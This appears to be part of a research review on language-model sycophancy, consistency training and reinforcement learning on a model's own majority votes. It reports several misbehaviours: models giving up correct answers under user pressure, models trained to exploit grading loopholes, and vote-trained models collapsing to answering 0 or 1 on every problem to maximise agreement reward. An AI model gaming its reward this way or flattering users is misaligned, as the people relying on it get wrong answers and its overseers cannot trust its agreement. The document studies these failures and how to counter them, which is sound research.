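Written reasoning can help a model keep its answer when a user challenges it, even if the reasoning is unsound. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a correct derivation, the user's challenge raised the rate of giving up the right answer by only 4 to 6 points. The increase was 17 to 32 points when the replacement gave just the final value and verdict. But a derivation with one round altered also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer it led to. These tests used 21 problems, and it was unclear whether the correct derivation helped on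 new ones.

### Agreement across different prompts

Repeating one prompt cannot reveal whether an answer depends on the wording, so an obvious alternative is to spread the samples over several versions of the question. If a model says Canberra in 10% of its samples for one wording and 90% for another, the pooled samples are evenly split. Scoring Canberra as 1 and any other answer as 0, the total variance divides into two parts:

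total variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the averages between prompts

Here it is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so 64% of the variation comes from the wording, and repeating either prompt would miss it.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the two ways of sampling on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. They sampled six answers per question, either by repeating the original wording or by asking six paraphrases once each. Paraphrasing made the variation among answers a better predictor of errors and did not reduce accuracy. They call this better calibration, but they measured it by AUROC, so it is evidence about ranking.

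A user's opinion may add information, so a model might be justified in changing its answer. It has no good reason to do so when the question is neutrally reworded or the options are reordered, since neither adds information, yet reordering often changed the majority answer in Ding's audit.

Opinionated prompts expose fragile answers that repeated sampling misses, as the unanimous moral scenarios showed. Whether fragile answers are more often wrong depends on the model. On the derivations given to Sonnet 4.6, a single challenge led it to abandon 57% of wrong answers and 6% of correct ones. Wrong answers were therefore more than nine times as likely to change, so a change was strong evidence that the original answer was wrong. Correct answers were about twice as likely to survive (94% against 43%), so survival was weaker evidence that an answer was right. For Haiku 4.5 under the confident opinion,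 wrong answers survived slightly more often than correct ones.

To test answers this way, a user therefore needs to know how the particular model behaves on questions with known answers. No study appears to have compared repeating a prompt, rewording it and adding an opinion to it, on the same factual questions and with the same number of samples for each, to see which best predicts errors.

### Training models to ignore opinions

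Removing the opinion before sampling works only if the opinion is easy to separate from the question, and in a long conversation users may reveal their views in many places. Consistency training instead changes the model so that it responds to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a neutral question, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same reply when the prompt also contains a user's preference for a wrong answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt with the preference to resemble those from the neutral prompt. Neither method needs an answer key for its training targets. The table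 shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both methods helped the four Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started out much more resistant, gained three points from BCT and almost nothing from ACT. Accuracy on the unmodified questions mostly changed by two points or less. Training on fresh answers from the model itself mattered, at least for Gemini. When Irpan and colleagues used old replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, Gemini's accuracy on neutral questions dropped from 90% to 66%.

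These figures measure only resistance to wrong suggestions. A model that ignores every opinion also ignores correct ones. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 0.8 of its samples and the right answer in 0.2 on the neutral question, and a well-informed user's suggestion would raise the right answer's share to 0.6. Training the model to match its neutral replies would bring that share back down to 0.2. By the Bayesian standard, a model should ignore users' opinions completely only if users know nothing that it has not already taken into account.

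Irpan and colleagues note that the method also assumes the model behaves well on the neutral prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it does not. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on examples in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The model then confirmed wrong answers too. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models.

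Sycophancy usually got worse, and only 25% of 174 runs across all seven methods reduced it. ACT increased it by 19 points on average and BCT by 10, although the BCT runs varied too much to be conclusive. Yet ACT and BCT reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, by 55 and 49 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that take the same form in every reply, such as the routine praise in sycophancy, and weakens faults that take many forms.

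They attribute the contrast with Irpan and colleagues to the models' starting point. Ordinary models usually answer neutral prompts without sycophancy, whereas these models' neutral replies often already contained the fault. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because one of their example neutral prompts asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives the model no opinion to agree with. Training models on their own greedy answers did not increase sycophancy (−0.7 points), while having them revise their answers first increased it by 7.8 points. So the way a method produces its training answers also seems to matter.

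The result is a reason for caution with models that are already sycophantic, but it doesn't show that consistency training would make ordinary models sycophantic. In Llama 3.1, the training raised sycophancy by 20 points on average when Africa and Mani had started from the base versions, but had almost no effect when they had started from the instruction-tuned versions. They also created the faults deliberately, and faults that arise naturally may respond differently.

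Even in ordinary models, resistance to one kind of misleading cue may not carry over to others. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT made GPT-OSS 20B less likely to follow the kind of cue it was trained on, but on average no less likely to follow other kinds.

Training can also make a model more likely to agree with the user. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether such training damages calibration on neutral questions, as some other post-training does. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain, then measured the probabilities it gave to the options on 1,000 MMLU questions. The ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, and despite the paper's title, the difference was not statistically significant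 (p = 0.38). The training may have been too short to change the model much, since the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled replies before training began. The experiment leaves open whether stronger training of this kind would make a model's confidence less reliable when no user has expressed an opinion.

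## Training a model on its own majority vote

A majority vote can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which normally requires an answer key or a program that checks answers. If the vote is right more often than a single sample, it can replace the answer key, and the model can train on questions that nobody has answered. But this rewards agreement, so agreement may rise even when the answers get no better.

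### Sample, vote, reward, update

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. Each round has four steps.

1. Draw 64 samples for each question and extract the final answers.
2. Treat the most common answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that matches the label and 0 to the others.
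4. Adjust the weights so that samples with above-average rewards for their question become more likely and the others less likely. (To save computation, this step uses only 32 of the 64 samples.)

The next round samples from the updated model, so the labels can change as training proceeds.

Suppose six of ten samples name Canberra as Australia's capital. The average reward is 0.6, so each Canberra sample is 0.4 above average and each of the others is 0.6 below it. The update therefore favours Canberra. If six samples had named Sydney, the same calculation would have favoured Sydney. If all ten samples match, none is above or below average, and the question contributes nothing to the update.

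The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
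| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA. On MATH-500, training on its own majority vote improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as training on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so the model was not just memorising answers.

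Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish and state an answer. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36.3% of the medium MATH-500 problems but only 25.9% of the easiest ones, which suggests that difficulty was not its main obstacle. Training cut its average reply to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its accuracy on them to 71.2%. In similar experiments in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), a program could extract an answer from only 67% of a base model's first replies. Replies without a readable answer earn no reward, so training on the majority vote teaches the model to state its answer in a readable format as well as to reason better.

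### Better than the vote that trained it

If a model gives its most common answer to a question with probability q, its expected reward for matching the majority vote is close to q, so the reward is highest when the model always gives that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training pushes the probability of that answer to 1 whether or not it is correct. If training on one question did not affect answers to others, the trained model's single answers could therefore at best match the original model's majority votes over many samples.

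After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own majority-vote answers to AMC problems, its single answers were over 20 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among 16 samples from the original model.

One proposed explanation is that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten samples contain 12 three times, 7 once and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 12, so the three 12s are wrongly rewarded and the 7 wrongly gets 0. The six other answers correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were so scattered.

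This doesn't fully explain the improvement. In the example, only wrong samples earn a reward, and the one right sample earns nothing. A reward of 0 for every sample would have been correct nine times out of ten and taught the model nothing. Explaining how the model gets better requires looking at what happens when training combines many questions.

### Agreement without accuracy

Longer training can destroy the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes using three larger sets of mathematics problems, then tested it on other problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels, and it roughly doubled by its peak. When the model trained on DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on true labels kept improving the model. After 1,200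 steps, the model trained on its own votes answered every question with a few incoherent tokens followed by the number 1.

A model that answers 1 every time earns the maximum reward because all its samples match. Solving every problem correctly would earn no more and is much more difficult to learn on hard problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model improved at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it answered 0 to every problem. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same behaviour in mathematics. The model could evidently still solve some problems, but the reward depended only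 on the final answer, and answering 0 was the safest way to match the other samples.

The outcome depends heavily on what the model has already learned. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, kept its gains from majority-vote rewards. Llama 3.2 3B failed at first, but could learn from its votes after fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems with long, written-out reasoning. It did better still if it had trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on solutions without the long reasoning did not help.

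A model can also fail without learning to give the same answer to every question. Wang and colleagues, whose analysis separated sampling error from a wrong modal answer, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all its majority votes were wrong, and training raised its agreement rate to nearly 1 while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but its near-perfect agreement at the end was no evidence of correctness.

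Small question sets sometimes prevent collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, their model settled on a fixed answer to nearly every question and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training then stops by itself, because unanimous samples produce no update. The AIME 2025 run shows that a small set offers no protection if the model settles on wrong answers.

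### How errors cancel across questions

Wilson and colleagues explain the improvement and its limits by looking at the whole batch of questions behind each update. A model uses the same weights for every question, so an update from one question also changes its answers to others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, and the overall effect depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels push the weights in a common direction.

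We can picture each question's contribution as an arrow showing how to change the weights. The batch update is the sum of the arrows. Compared with the update from true labels, an update from votes can differ in two ways. It may be shorter in the right direction, which mostly just slows learning, or it may have a sideways part that leads elsewhere. Let R be the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the true-label update. The main proposition is

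R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong majority answer, s_g is the typical length of a question's arrow under true labels, and s_e is the typical length of the sideways error from a wrong label. The alignments ρ_g and ρ_e measure how closely the arrows in each group point the same way. An alignment of 0 means they have no common direction, and 1 means they are identical.

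The formula comes from the same arithmetic used earlier for the effective number of correlated votes. The sum of B arrows with typical length s and alignment ρ has a squared length of B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ). The length of the sum grows only with the square root of B if the arrows are unaligned, because they mostly cancel, but it eventually grows in proportion to B if they share a direction. Dividing the squared length of the summed errors by that of the true-label update gives the proposition.

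Suppose half the labels are wrong, the errors are as long as the true arrows, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unaligned, R is 0.29 with 256 questions and 0.10 with 2,560, and it keeps falling towards zero as the batch grows. With the same error rate but errors as aligned as the true arrows, R is 0.54 with 256 questions and 0.50 with 2,560, and larger batches can't reduce it below 0.50.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment under true labels was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The alignment of the voting errors was below 0.001 in both groups, about the same as for random rewards. The first batch had 76 questions on which the majority was wrong but some samples were right. The update from votes still made the right answer more likely on an estimated 82% of these, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

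### Comparing the updates on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two true-label updates from different questions don't match perfectly, so the fair test is whether an update from votes matches a true-label update as well as another true-label update does. They split each set of questions in half and compared updates across the halves. The last column estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions.

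| Model | True labels vs true labels | Votes vs true labels | Votes vs true labels, unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column is the second column divided by the geometric mean of the agreement among true-label updates and the agreement among vote updates. This corrects for the noise from using a limited number of questions. The estimates are all close to 1, and sampling error can take them slightly above it. The estimates for the two Llama models are less certain, with ranges from about 0.92 to 1.07.

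These comparisons leave out questions on which every sample is right or every sample is wrong, because true labels produce no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that excluded 92 of 256 questions. When every sample is wrong but the answers differ, voting can still produce an update, which can only favour a wrong answer. Including the excluded questions left the estimated direction almost unchanged, at 0.985, but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The match in direction is therefore an average over large batches, and a set made up mostly of questions the model never gets right could behave very differently.

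### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

The strongest evidence that common direction matters more than the error rate comes from corrupting true rewards. Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base samples in two ways, either at random or by marking the longest right replies as wrong and the shortest wrong replies as right. The table gives the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the true-label update for unlimited questions.

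| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors don't change the direction of the average update. If each reward has a chance ε of being reversed, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε. The difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, but right answers still get more reward as long as ε is below one half. With 30% of rewards reversed, the average update is 40% as long and points the same way. The rule, by contrast, trains the model to write shorter replies on every question, and at 30% this effect is stronger than the training toward correct answers.

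Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these samples, and its estimated cosine was 0.997. A separately trained reward model had a slightly lower cosine, 0.982, perhaps because it gives higher rewards to certain kinds of reply on every question.

The theory also fits the collapses. Once 0 or 1 starts to win votes on many unrelated questions, those wrong labels all reward the same answer, so the errors push the model in the same direction and no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues did not observe this stage, because the latest point they analysed was step 20, after about 5,100 questions, and accuracy on DAPO peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600. They also expect voting to fail where misconceptions recur across many questions, but did not test that.

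### What true labels still add

Training on majority votes and training on true labels update a model in nearly the same direction at each step, but the resulting models differ. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base both ways on the same questions. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with training on votes and by 26.2 with training on true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples had risen by only 2.6 points with training on votes, compared with 9.9 with training on true labels. Training on votes therefore mostly taught the model to give in one sample the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

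Training also corrected some votes on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those (20%) had a right one afterwards, compared with about 7% from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 right majority answers became wrong. A model can beat its own initial vote this way because what it learns from questions where the vote is right carries over to others.

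Small errors that persist from step to step may explain part of the remaining gap. Between steps 3 and 11, the voting errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true-label updates. The voting errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, which is consistent with a cause other than noise within each batch.

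Training on votes also made agreement a less reliable guide to accuracy. On the training questions, the average share of samples that matched the vote was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct at the start of training, and 15 points higher at the end. When the model was trained on true labels instead, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. These runs all used a single model from the Qwen family. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so the results may not carry over to other families.

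### Labels that predict one another

Agreement can also be between answers to different questions, rather than repeated answers to one question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method labels a set of claims as true or false, looking for labels that the model can predict from one another, and then trains the model on those labels.

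The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The method calculates P by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the other labelled claims, and adding up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could score well by labelling every claim true, much as a model trained on votes can score well by always answering 0.

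There are far too many combinations of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), then return to step 2.

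T is the search temperature, which is unrelated to sampling temperature and decreases over time. At T = 1, the search accepts 14% of changes that lower the score by 2. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models. It matched training on true labels at judging GSM8K solutions and TruthfulQA answers, and it beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. At guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, it reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on true labels, while people reached 60%. The model's ability mattered. On TruthfulQA, the method fell somewhat short of training on true labels with the 8-billion-parameter model but not with the 70-billion-parameter one.

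The researchers also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, and then trained the assistant on the reward model's scores. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. These evaluation scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure how well the assistant met that model's standards rather than user satisfaction.

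The method fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun counted as better, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. Labels based on ordinary poetic quality can be just as coherent as labels based on the sun, and the score doesn't depend on which the user wants. The same could happen with truth if another pattern, such as what most people believe, were easier for the model to predict.

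*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. It measures coherence by predicting each answer from those before it and summing the log-probabilities. By the chain rule of probability, this sum is the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole set of answers. Internal Coherence Maximization instead predicts each label from all the others.

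The two scores can differ a great deal when there are few labels. Suppose the model gives either label to the first of two claims with probability 0.5, and gives the second claim the same label with probability 0.9. Using base-2 logarithms, the coherence of two matching labels is log 0.5 + log 0.9 = −1.15. If each label also has a probability of 0.9 given the other, the second score is 2 × log 0.9 = −0.30. The difference becomes small relative to the scores once the model has enough examples that more would barely change its predictions. The theory explains what the search approximately maximises, but both scores come from the model's own probabilities, so answers can fit the model's existing predictions and score highly even if they are false.

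### Skipping or discounting weak votes

One remedy for collapse is to train only on questions where agreement is high. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's votes agreed most. Accuracy did not collapse over three passes through these problems, and it became comparable to the accuracy from training on the full set with true labels. But the rewards soon neared their maximum, so the filtering may only have delayed collapse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly uses a vote as a positive label only if it meets a strict standard of consensus, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

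Another option is to make smaller updates when the vote is weak. Wang and colleagues do this by comparing samples that match the chosen answer with samples that do not. When agreement is low, they give more weight to comparisons the model already gets right, judged by the vote, which change it less. They also store unanimous answers and retrain on them if a later vote disagrees. They tested five models on six benchmarks and scored the final version of each model, even if an earlier one had been better. The table counts the outcomes in the 30 model-benchmark combinations.

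| Training signal | Improved on the original model | Ended below it | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy in the model's predictions | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Votes exchanged between a question and a rewording | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Vote with smaller updates when agreement is low | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Making the updates depend on agreement raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500. Storing earlier answers raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. But the method still collapsed with Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025. It discounts votes that might change if the model were sampled again, so it doesn't protect against a stable wrong consensus.

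The third row is an early version of the method in *Co-rewarding*, which uses the vote on a question to reward answers to a reworded version, and the vote on the reworded version to reward answers to the original. *Co-rewarding* reports more stable training than with ordinary votes, but in this comparison the early version beat ordinary votes in only two of the 30 combinations. Rewording cannot expose a mistake that the model makes under both wordings.

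Keeping the labels fixed prevents them from drifting as the model changes, so the model can't earn rewards by changing them. Shafayat and colleagues took votes from the original model once and trained on those labels throughout. This kept training stable and gave accuracy similar to that from updated votes. But fixed labels may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the progress in the true-label direction, compared with 98% for labels from the current model.

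### Adding outside checks

Correcting a stable wrong consensus requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before rewarding them, so a verified answer can beat a more popular wrong one. The benefit depends on how often the check finds errors, and in Ma and Zhang's tests, running programs corrected only a few votes. But a few corrections could matter more in training than in a single vote, because an uncorrected error can gain support in every round.

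Researchers can also use a small labelled set to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and measured accuracy on them during training. It peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so stopping there preserved most of the gains. They could not have used the reward to find this step, because it jumped just as accuracy began to collapse.
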